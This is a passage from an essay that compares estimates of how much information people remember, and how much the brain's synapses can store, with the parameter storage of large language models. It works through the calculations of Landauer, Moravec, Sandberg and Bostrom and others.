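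Another idea was to have a program read the Web, but Minsky thought the Web left out the knowledge a reader needs to understand it. In his example, Mary is going to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank and it makes no sound. Everyone understands that she has no money for a present, but writers rarely explain that coins rattle or that guests bring gifts.

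He was equally doubtful about very large neural networks. He granted that they could learn useful things, but expected them to "never develop much cleverness", because they represent all their knowledge as numbers. He argued that without higher "reflective levels", they could not represent the concepts needed to understand what those numbers mean.

Today's language models combine all three methods. They are very large neural networks that start with random numbers and learn mostly from the Web. The missing knowledge turned out to be less of an obstacle than Minsky thought. Writers may never state that coins rattle, but they write stories in which someone is disappointed by a silent piggy bank, and a model has to learn the connection to predict such stories well.

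Networks that store everything as numbers have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so Minsky's prediction was wrong. Reasoning models learned to write out and check intermediate steps through further training of the same numerical parameters, and their developers did not add a separate system for concepts. The prediction would therefore still be wrong even if these models have the reflective levels he asked for.

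Minsky criticized the three methods but thought researchers should find ways to use them all. An imaginary architect in the chapter complains that Minsky has been very negative and suggests combining the methods so that each makes up for the others' faults, and Minsky agrees.

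## Measuring what people remember

Minsky and Lenat counted facts by asking themselves what a person must know. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much do People Remember?*, instead used experiments on other people's memories. He concluded that an adult holds about a billion bits of learned information, the same number Turing had guessed. He hoped to help answer questions such as "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?", for which he thought an estimate to within an order of magnitude would do.

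### Memory as a telephone line

Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, which had close ties to Bell Labs, where Shannon had developed information theory to study telephone lines. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1988), explains Landauer's method as an extension of that work. In this account, memory is a line that carries messages from the past to the future, and an experimenter can measure its capacity by comparing what goes in with what comes out. The experimenter doesn't need to know how the brain stores things.

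Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables, sentences and short passages of music. The experimenters tested their memory minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. These questions can detect memories too faint to describe, because even a vague impression makes the right answer a little more likely.

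People can also get answers right from general knowledge, so many of the experiments included a second group who had never seen the material. Only the difference between the groups counts as memory. Suppose people who read a passage correctly judge 80% of true-or-false statements about it, and people who did not read it correctly judge 60%. By Shannon's formula, an answer that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits and one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits, so reading the passage added about 0.25 bits per statement. Adding this up over the whole passage and dividing by the seconds spent studying it gives the learning rate in bits per second.

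### One picture test worked through

Landauer used a simple model of picture tests, and *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) sets it out in full. In the model, the brain gives each picture a random code of b bits and stores only the code. At the test, the person sees an old picture beside a new one and has to choose the old one. The new picture also gets a random code. If this code matches one of the n stored codes, both pictures seem familiar and the person has to guess. Otherwise, the person chooses correctly.

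The chance that the new picture's code matches none of the stored ones is (1 − 1/2ᵇ)ⁿ. If p is the share of correct answers, this chance equals 2p − 1, which gives:

b = −log₂[1 − (2p − 1)^(1/n)]

Someone who had never seen the pictures would be right half the time, and the formula then gives zero bits.

In 1970, the psychologist Lionel Standing and two colleagues showed people 2,560 photographs once each, for 5 or 10 seconds. The viewers later chose correctly about 90% of the time. With p at 0.9, 2p − 1 is 0.8, its 2,560th root is 0.999913, and b is 13.5 bits per photograph. Dividing by the viewing time gives 2.7 bits a second for 5-second viewings and 1.35 for 10-second ones.

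If the model describes something real about memory, the code length should not depend much on how many pictures people saw. Landauer found 10.0 bits for an experiment in which people saw 20 pictures and answered 99% correctly, and 10.2 bits for one in which they saw 400 and answered 86% correctly. Larger experiments gave up to 14 bits.

### Two bits a second for a lifetime

According to Merkle, people remembered very nearly two bits a second, whatever the material. At that rate, a person who learned for 16 hours a day over 70 years would take in 2.9 billion bits.

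People would forget some of this. Testing them after a delay already excludes whatever they forget within minutes or days, but not what they forget over years. A lifetime estimate therefore also needs a rate of long-term forgetting, for which Landauer used published estimates. If people lost 3% of their store each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would have about 1.2 billion bits after 70 years instead of 2.9 billion, a reduction of less than half an order of magnitude. Real forgetting is less uniform. *Visual memory*, a review article, describes a study in which people could still recognise almost all their classmates' yearbook photographs 50 years after leaving school.

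Lesk's *How Much Information Is There In the World?* lists five estimates by Landauer of how much people remember: 1.8, 3.4, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5 billion bits. Landauer based them on how fast people take in text and pictures, how fast they forget, and how much information adults need for their normal tasks. The average is 1.8 billion bits, or 227 megabytes. The highest estimate is seven times the lowest, which is close agreement for this subject. But any estimate based on a learning rate assumes that people learn all day as fast as they do in a laboratory session, although much of an ordinary day offers little that is new.

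Landauer used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), which describes this part of his work, puts a typical adult's vocabulary at 40,000 words and idioms. At Landauer's rate, the sounds of that vocabulary would take 1.2 to 2 million bits, around a thousandth of the total.

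Secondary accounts don't always agree on Landauer's rate. Lesk also gives it as about a byte a second, four times Merkle's figure. Counting hours asleep, he gets a lifetime total of 2 gigabytes, nearly nine times the average of the five results he lists.

### What others concluded from it

Merkle distrusted earlier, far higher estimates based on the brain's anatomy, because the brain is highly redundant and nobody knew how many of its connections store memories. If a person's memory takes up only a few hundred megabytes, he argued, engineers could match human skills and abilities with little more hardware than they already had, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

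Meeting that condition by today's methods takes far more computation than 1988 hardware could have supplied, even if that hardware could have run a useful mind. The small model MNN-Pocket needs about 0.6 billion operations per token. The fastest supercomputers of 1988 performed about two billion operations a second, so they could have run it at about three tokens a second. But its pretraining took roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations, which would have taken one of those machines over 100,000 years.

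In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) made a similar calculation. Learning two bits a second for twelve hours a day over 100 years would add up to about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. He added that nobody seems to have memorised even a hundred books word for word. He counted 130 million bits in Shakespeare's complete works, so learning them would take at least four years. This estimate is too long, because the works have only about five million characters. They take up some 40 million bits as plain text, and at Shannon's rate of about one bit per letter they contain around 5 million bits of information. Learning that much at two bits a second would take two months.

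Others had reached similar totals by different methods. *On Counting Wisps* (Westbury, 2015) credits the scientist Robert Hooke with the first estimate, in 1666. Hooke multiplied the speed of his own thinking by his lifespan and got two billion bits for himself. He estimated a twentieth of that for an average person. Westbury also recalls a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer put a person's knowledge of words at 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes, which Westbury found implausibly low.

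### What people remember and what remembering takes

Hunter criticized Landauer's estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), published in the journal *Cognitive Science*. Landauer replied in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988) that he had measured how much people remember and had made no claim about the capacities that let them do it.

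A person who remembers a billion bits may need a much larger store to record them, find the relevant ones and use them. Similarly, a letter may take up a few thousand bytes, but writing and finding it on a computer takes a word processor and an operating system thousands of times larger. This difference matters to anyone who wants to build a machine, and Merkle's conclusion about hardware depends on ignoring it. According to Lesk, Landauer himself pointed out that the brain seems to store information very inefficiently so that it can use it well.

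### What the tests leave out

Merkle and Minsky both noticed that Landauer's experiments did not cover physical skills, such as riding a bicycle (Merkle's example) or painting and skiing (Minsky's). Minsky knew of no sound estimate for such skills but saw no reason why people should learn them any faster than what Landauer tested. Like the fact counts that Dreyfus attacked, Landauer's tests measure knowledge a person can use to answer a question.

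Subtracting one group's score from the other's also removes everything both groups already knew, such as English, how to recognise a teapot from any angle and how stories usually go. The result measures how fast an adult adds to this knowledge, so a lifetime total based on it assumes that a baby acquires the knowledge at the same rate.

Remembering new material depends heavily on what people already know. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes experiments by Shoval, Gronau and Makovski in which people studied more than 200 pictures of everyday objects. They then chose among four pictures: the one they had seen, a new one, and a mirror image of each. Lightly scrambling the pictures made memory much worse, and when the pictures were completely scrambled, people did only slightly better than chance. Even with intact pictures,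 they were poor at remembering which way an object such as a teapot had faced. People probably remember a picture of a teapot largely by linking it to what they already know about teapots. The 13.5 bits in the photograph experiment would then include only the link, not the existing knowledge.

People also have memories they don't notice, which a test that asks only what they remember would miss. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, people saw unfamiliar objects that were hard to recall consciously. About three weeks later, this viewing still affected their judgments about which objects they had seen.

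### Finer details in pictures

In the older picture experiments, the new picture was usually very different from the old one, so remembering "a wedding" was enough to choose correctly. Brady and colleagues tested finer memories. Fourteen adults looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. They then chose between pairs of pictures of three kinds:

| New picture | Correct answers |
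|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 92.5% |
| Another object of the same kind | 87.6% |
| The same object in a different state or pose | 87.2% |

The viewers didn't know which objects would come up or which details would matter. Landauer's formula gives 13.8 bits for telling one kind of object from another. Brady and colleagues added two bits for identifying the particular object and two for its state, because two extra bits leave a one-in-four chance of a match, and so about 12.5% errors. The total is 17.8 bits per object, or 5.9 bits per second of viewing, which is three times Landauer's rate. All 2,500 memories together still come to 44,500 bits, less than six kilobytes.

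This is a lower bound, since each new kind of question could reveal more stored detail. Brady and colleagues warn against adding up the bits from a thousand questions, because the answers would overlap. They also stress that the bits in this model are like addresses that keep memories apart, and don't measure what is in the memories. The model would give the same result for coloured letters as for landscapes if people scored equally well on both.

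People seem to learn at a rate similar to Landauer's even when they aren't trying to memorise. In *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017) showed 116 pictures, for three seconds each, to children aged four and six, and told them only to watch for repeats. When the children then had to choose between a picture they had seen and one of a different kind of object, they were right 96.5% of the time. That gives 10.4 bits per picture, or 3.5 bits a second.

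Memory scores vary with the test procedure, so Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, tested the same memories in the same people in different ways. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* cites an experiment in which people recognised about 85% of 400 pictures of doors. When the experimenters removed the details around the doors, accuracy fell by 20%. A high score may therefore reflect memory of a few helpful details rather than of the full picture.

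### How many bits a language takes

Landauer's comparisons leave out the knowledge of language that both groups share, but Mollica and Piantadosi estimated it directly. They measured the information learned as the reduction in a learner's uncertainty. For example, a child who learns which of eight equally likely meanings a word has gains three bits.

| Part of English | How they estimated it | Bits |
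|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds, 15 bits each | 750 |
| Sounds of words | 40,000 words, 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words, 300 bits each | 12 million |
| How common words are | 40,000 words, 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Choosing the right structure for 111 varied sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Spread over 18 years, this is about 1,900 bits a day, which would take 16 minutes to memorize at Landauer's rate of two bits a second.

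Almost all of the estimate comes from word meanings, its least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a region in a space with many dimensions. They compared how far nouns lie from their near and distant neighbours in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that locating a meaning takes about one bit per dimension. They took the number of dimensions, 300, from a 1997 study by Landauer and Susan Dumais. For their lower bound, they assumed that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words, which still takes 554,000 bits.

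The estimate of two bits for how common a word is came from an online experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more frequent. They were right 76.6% of the time, about what people would manage if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits. The grammar figure is surprisingly low, but it covers only sentence structure. The overall estimate also leaves out several things a fluent speaker knows, including tone of voice, how conversations work and which words usually go together.

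### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures the speed of human behaviour instead of memory. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is ten bits a second at about one bit per character. This figure leaves out how hard and exactly when the typist hits each key, because neither affects the text.

They found similar rates in very different activities. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in 11.8 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 17.7 bits a second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes at 4.9. But their table also lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "ten" is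 a rough figure.

Someone who took in ten bits a second, day and night for 100 years, and forgot nothing would hold about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a card-memorising champion, but the champion's actual rate would give 7 gigabytes. Both totals are upper limits, because people sleep, forget and seldom work at full speed.

Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to argue that people are not taking in far more information without noticing it. Researchers raised the kittens among vertical stripes, and parts of their visual brain rewired to match. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, so even perfect adaptation required only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The same two bits apply everywhere in the visual field, so the brain needs to learn them only once.

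This is a good argument about simple patterns such as the angles of lines, but learning to see also includes learning to tell thousands of kinds of object apart. Image-recognition networks reuse their parameters across the whole picture, as Zheng and Meister describe, yet still need a million or more to sort pictures into a thousand categories. At 16 bits each, a million parameters take up 16 million bits, which is far more than two bits but much less than Landauer's billion.

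Physical skill is harder to measure. Pianists spend years learning to control the force and timing of each keystroke, so a count that ignores these misses most of what they learned. Zheng and Meister concede that an information rate for dancing would be hard even to define.

### The billion bits beside the models

Landauer's estimate is functional, meaning it is based on what people can be shown to remember rather than on brain anatomy. He counted memories of every kind, including nonsense syllables, so the table uses the rate for raw memory, 3.6 bits per parameter.

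| Ability | Model | Bits it can store | Orders of magnitude above a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | GPT-4 | 2.3 trillion | 3.4 |
| Passing as human, with a real human alongside | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.5 trillion | 3.2 |
| Over 60% on MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 billion | 0.7 |
| Half of the GSM8K problems | MNN-Pocket | 1.1 billion | 0.0 |

The first two rows compare Landauer's estimate with early successes. Given Li's range for GPT-4's size, the error in the first row is between 2.9 and 3.9 orders of magnitude. The last two rows use the smallest models known to reach a fixed score on school and exam questions, because nobody has published how small a model can be and still hold a conversation or answer commonsense questions as well as a person. Using Landauer's average of 1.8 billion bits instead of a round billion would lower every figure by about a quarter of an order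 of magnitude.

The first model to succeed at tasks that take a professional a day has no published size. If it had about 4.7 trillion parameters, which is Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, Landauer's figure is 4.2 orders of magnitude too low. No one yet knows how small such a model could be.

The estimate was far too low for the first capable models but close to right for small models that can do schoolwork. It could still be right for a whole mind, depending on what large models use the extra space for.

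### Why large models hold so much more

People may also hold far more information than Landauer found, because his tests missed language, perception and skill. Later measurements limit how much of the gap between people and GPT-4 this can explain. The upper estimate for language is 41 million bits, 4% of Landauer's billion. If people remembered everything they could take in at Zheng and Meister's ten bits a second, they would hold 30 billion bits, still 1.9 orders of magnitude below what GPT-4 can store. To hold as much as GPT-4, people would have to learn a great deal unconsciously, and Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how that could happen.

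Models may also waste space on useless text. If junk reduced GPT-4's useful knowledge twentyfold, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, that would account for 1.3 of the 3.4 orders of magnitude. Models also seem to waste space on word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi allow 300 bits for a word's meaning, while Llama 3.1 405B starts with 16,384 numbers for each token in its vocabulary, or about 262,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

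Large models store more facts than any person remembers. Memorising the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li allow for English Wikipedia and textbooks would take Landauer's average learner more than a dozen lifetimes. Large models also store facts about obscure software, minor officials and the research of little-known scientists, in many languages. Li found that recall of such facts hardly improves at a fixed model size, which suggests that they take up much of a model's capacity.

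Breadth and waste together could explain most of the gap, and results from small models support this. Qwen2.5-1.5B gets its MMLU score with capacity for only about five times what Landauer estimated a person remembers over a lifetime. But it reasons much less well than an educated adult, and nobody knows how much of that shortfall comes from its size. A fairer test of Landauer's number would be to build a model that knows roughly what one person knows and reasons as well as that person, then shrink it until it no longer does.

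## Counting synapses

Landauer measured what people remember, but other researchers estimated the brain's storage space by multiplying its number of connections by an assumed number of bits for each. Their estimates should be compared with the space a model's parameters take up. Most lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ bits, at least a hundred thousand times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits.

### Three factors and their errors

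A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons through its synapses. Some synapses pass signals on more strongly than others, and learning changes their strength. If the brain keeps its memories in these strengths, its storage space is:

bits = neurons × synapses per neuron × bits per synapse

Nobody knows exactly how many neurons the human brain has, how many synapses each neuron has, or how many bits each synapse stores. *On human nanoscale synaptome* considers cases from 30 billion to 138 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Published estimates of the information in a synapse range from 0.25 to 8 bits. Multiplying the lowest values gives 7.5 × 10¹² bits and multiplying the highest gives 3.3 × 10¹⁶, a difference of 3.6 orders of magnitude.

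All three factors are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The ranges span about 0.7, 1.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.7² + 1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.2 orders of magnitude

But the average number of synapses per neuron depends on which neurons are counted. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* quotes an estimate of 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 7 × 10¹⁴ in total. It also gives counts of 10 billion and 20 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Most of the other neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive only a handful of inputs each. If only the cortical neurons have 7,000 synapses each, the total is about 10¹⁴. Applying a figure typical of the cortex to every neuron in the brain therefore gives too many synapses, which may be why some published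 totals are near 10¹⁴ and others near 10¹⁵.

### The main estimates

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the cortex has about five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each, and mentioned a colleague's estimate of 300,000 each. These figures imply between 10¹³ and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ synapses. Good did not convert them to bits, but used them to argue that an intelligent machine would probably have to do a huge number of things at once, as the brain does. He also recognized that a machine with reliable parts might not need to do so many, because the brain must duplicate some of its work to compensate for unreliable neurons.

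In the same essay, Good wrote that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. At 100 bits per statement, the rate used above for Cyc's assertions, that is a billion bits, the same as Turing's and Landauer's figures. Good thought computers could already store this much. He was more impressed by human recall, and expected a machine to need its parallel hardware mainly to find the right statement quickly.

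In *Can We Know the Universe?* (1979), the astronomer Carl Sagan assumed that a brain has 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each and one bit per connection, and concluded that it can know at most 10¹⁴ things. He compared this with the number of atoms in a speck of salt, which is far larger. But a perfect salt crystal repeats the same pattern throughout, so about ten bits can specify the position of every atom. Similarly, counting a brain's parts gives the information in it only if the parts vary independently.

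The 1988 special issue of *Daedalus*, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains two estimates. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, put the number of synapses at 10¹⁵ and warned that this could be wrong by a factor of about 100. He allowed one byte for the long-term strength of each synapse and four more for its short-term chemical state. One byte per synapse comes to 10¹⁵ bytes, but Schwartz gives the brain's long-term memory as 10¹⁶ bytes. In another article, David Waltz, who worked on a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, cites Schwartz for a total of 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, forty times what Schwartz's synapse count gives at one byte each. Neither article explains the differences between these figures.

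Schwartz noted that a machine might need many orders of magnitude less computation than such estimates suggest if somebody discovered the logical content of the brain's activity. Waltz thought building the hardware might be the easiest part. Researchers would also have to fill the memory with important material, and he expected this to require machines that learn from experience.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the widest survey, a roadmap for copying a human brain into a computer. They calculated the storage needed at several levels of detail because nobody knew how detailed a working copy would have to be.

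| Level of detail | What the computer stores | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | 10⁷ connections, 3 bytes each | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections, 5 bytes each | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁵ connections, 8 bytes each | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Electrical state within neurons | 10¹⁶ variables, 1 byte each | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Proteins and small molecules | 10¹⁹ variables, 1 byte each | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
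| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules, 31 bytes each | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

The estimates span 19 orders of magnitude. They are for copying a particular brain, which could take far more storage than building a different machine with the same abilities. In the estimate for individual neurons, half of the eight bytes record which cells a synapse connects. An artificial network with a regular layout doesn't need to store this, because a parameter's position in the file shows what it connects.

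Sandberg and Bostrom also collected other people's estimates. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumes 10¹⁴ connections but comes to only 10¹² bits, a hundredth of a bit per connection. The neuroscientist Christopher Cherniak's 1990 estimate is 10¹³ bits, based on 10 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. The list should be checked before use, because one entry gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits when its stated assumptions multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷.

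### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to avoid guessing what a synapse does by comparing the retina with robot vision software that does the same job. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is part of the brain, and scientists understand its job fairly well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the comparison to work out how much computing it takes to match a piece of nerve tissue. He had already used this approach in a 1988 book.

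One detection took about 100 computer instructions:

1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina:

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

This is an estimate of speed. To estimate storage, Moravec went back to counting synapses. He allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes (8 × 10¹⁴ bits). Together, the two estimates gave one byte of memory for each instruction per second. That is about the same ratio as in computers since the 1940s, and he took this as a sign that both estimates were right.

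Scaling by volume is the weak step. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons multiplies the retina's work by only 1,000 and gives 10¹² instructions a second. Both versions also assume that the rest of the brain is as easy to replace with efficient code as the retina. Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check. It had about a thirtieth of his estimated power for a brain when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so an estimate ten times larger would have fitted just as well if Kasparov had applied one three-hundredth.

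Language models provide a better check. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 800 billion operations per token, and a person speaks three or four tokens a second, so running the model at the pace of speech takes about 3 × 10¹² operations a second. If an operation counts as an instruction, Moravec's figure is 1.5 orders of magnitude too high and the version based on neurons is half an order of magnitude too low. This is very good for a forecast made when programs could barely follow a road. However, the comparison covers only running a finished model, and training one takes vastly more computation.

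Llama also roughly matches Moravec's ratio of memory to speed. It stores each parameter in two bytes and uses it in about two operations per token, so at one token a second it has about one byte for each operation per second. This match is no evidence about brains, because it follows from how the network works and would hold at any size.

In a published discussion of the paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Moravec wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Llama's parameters take up 0.8 terabytes and Kimi K2's take up 2.1. Moravec's phrase is too vague to score, because it could mean a few terabytes, which would be very close, or his figure of 100 terabytes for the whole brain.

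### How many bits a synapse holds

Sagan's one bit per synapse and Moravec's eight were guesses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure the number. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue six thousandths of a millimetre across from a rat's hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, tiny knobs on the receiving branch of a neuron, and a bigger spine means a stronger synapse.

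Sometimes the same incoming fibre makes two synapses on the same branch. Both have received the same signals, so learning should have made them the same size, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's size. The researchers found ten such pairs and added seven from two other animals. The paired spines were almost the same size, typically varying by about 8% around their average. When the fibre's two synapses were on different branches, their spines were no more alike in size than spines chosen at random.

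The largest spines had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With 8% variation, about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, each a little under a fifth larger than the one below. Choosing among 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. "Distinguishable" here means an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Raising that threshold to 76% leaves 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice matters little. The small sample is a bigger concern, and the researchers also left out a group of three synapses whose sizes did not all match, on the grounds that they shared a single swelling of the fibre and probably competed for resources.

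Some of the same researchers later reanalysed the block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the spines into non-overlapping size classes and found 24, give or take about five. If every class were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.6 bits, but some were more common than others, which lowers the entropy to 4.1 bits. Both figures are slightly below the earlier estimate of 4.7 bits for this tissue, although the Salk Institute (2024), where several of the researchers work, announced that the new method accounted for ten times more information storage.

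Other tissue gives lower figures. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five synapse sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) used published measurements from several mammals, including humans. They found 2 to 3 bits on average in a spine's volume or surface area, and 4 to 5 bits in its length. Length may reveal little about a synapse's strength, though, because Bartol and colleagues saw no link between the length of a spine's neck and the size of its head.

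Synapses could also store information in their location. Sandberg and Bostrom's collection of estimates includes one of 10⁸⁴³² bits, which they point out is far more than physics allows. The figure appears to be a count of possibilities mistaken for a number of bits, because it roughly equals the number of ways a neuron could choose 1,000 partners out of 100 billion. The base-2 logarithm of that count is 28,000 bits per neuron, or 28 per synapse. Real neurons can reach only a small fraction of the others, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite geometrical studies that suggest 3 to 5 bits per synapse.

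These figures describe what an observer could read from a synapse under a microscope. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain has no such observer, and that the relevant measure is how much a network can store and then retrieve through the firing of its neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom report slightly under 1 bit per synapse for model networks that recall stored patterns, and 0.25 bits for models fitted to one type of neuron in the cerebellum. Having more possible sizes also doesn't always let a synapse store more. According to *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, in a network with few synapses, the information stored per synapse barely depends on how many strengths each can take.

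Similarly, a model takes up 16 bits per parameter but can memorise only 3.6. The best current estimate of the brain's storage space is 2 to 5 bits per synapse, or 2 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits for a brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Sagan's guess of one bit per synapse and Moravec's of one byte were both surprisingly close, though Sagan's was a little low and Moravec's a little high.

### The estimates beside the models

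For common sense, the comparison is with GPT-4, which takes up about 10¹³ bits if its estimated size is right.

| Estimate | Connections | Bits for each | Total bits | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 0.01 | 10¹² | −1.0 |
| Sagan, 1979 | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10¹⁴ | 1.0 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 8 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 |
| Schwartz, 1988, recalculated | 10¹⁵ | 8 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 |
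| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, individual neurons | 10¹⁵ | 64 | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 |
| Waltz, 1988 | not stated | not stated | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 |

Every figure in the last column rises by 0.2 for passing as human in conversation, where the comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B. If the first model to succeed at professional tasks that take a day was as large as Li estimates GPT-5.5 to be, Sagan's estimate was almost exactly right and Moravec's was one order of magnitude too high.

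Only Kurzweil's estimate was too low, because he allowed just a hundredth of a bit per connection. The list includes no argument for that figure. The anatomical estimates look much worse when compared with the smallest models. Sagan's, for example, is 4.9 orders of magnitude above MNN-Pocket's 1.4 billion bits.

Comparing connections with parameters directly avoids having to choose a number of bits for each.

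| Model | Parameters | Orders of magnitude below 10¹⁴ synapses | Below 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 634 billion | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (estimate) | 4.7 trillion | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Llama passed as human more than half the time with at most 0.4% as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. Even GPT-5.5 has less than 5% as many, yet the strongest models of 2026 finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day and have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

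By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a cat has about 3% as many synapses as a human, a rat 0.26% and a mouse 0.1%. If a person has 10¹⁴, a cat has 3 trillion, a rat 260 billion and a mouse 100 billion. By this measure, GPT-4 falls between a rat and a cat. GPT-4 can write an essay, which no cat can, but as LeCun often says, no machine can do what a house cat does. The number of connections is evidently a poor guide to what a system can do unless we also know how it learned and from what.

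### Whether a parameter is like a synapse

Synapses and neural network parameters are both adjustable strengths that scale a signal passing from one unit to another, and learning consists largely of adjusting them. This resemblance is why the two are compared, but there are several reasons to think that a parameter accomplishes more than a synapse.

Counting synapses can overstate the information a task requires, because a computer can reuse parameters where the brain has to build the same circuit many times. Moravec's programs detected an edge with about 100 instructions, which take up a few thousand bits, and ran the same instructions at every point in the image. The retina needs separate cells for every point, 100 million in all, and so at least 100 million synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, counting them would overstate the information in the retina's edge detector by a factor of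 more than 10,000. Like Moravec's programs, a language model reuses its parameters, applying the same ones to every token. The retina is an extreme case, since much of the brain is less repetitive, but any circuit that the brain has to build many times inflates the count in the same way.

The brain also has to tolerate faults. Schwartz describes how a growing neuron extends towards cells with the right chemical markers, a process too crude to produce exact wiring. About 15% of a newborn mammal's neurons die in infancy, many of them apparently because they formed poor connections. Karbowski and Urban say that small spines can vanish within days, and therefore think that memories reside in whole populations of synapses. If the brain works despite all this, many of its synapses must share information instead of each holding their own. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), which uses Sagan's figures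 of 10¹⁴ synapses at one bit each, also warns that synapses are not completely independent. Models have some redundancy too. PrismML cut parameters from 16 bits to 1.7 with little loss, but that is only about one order of magnitude.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has remarked that large language models contain far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections. He suspects that their learning method is better than the brain's at packing knowledge into connections. Landauer's results allow a rough estimate of the difference. If people remember 1.8 billion bits and have 10¹⁴ synapses, they remember one bit for every 55,000 synapses. Networks can memorise 3.6 bits per parameter, about 200,000 times as much per connection. Even if people held Zheng and Meister's upper limit of 30 billion bits, the ratio would be 12,000.

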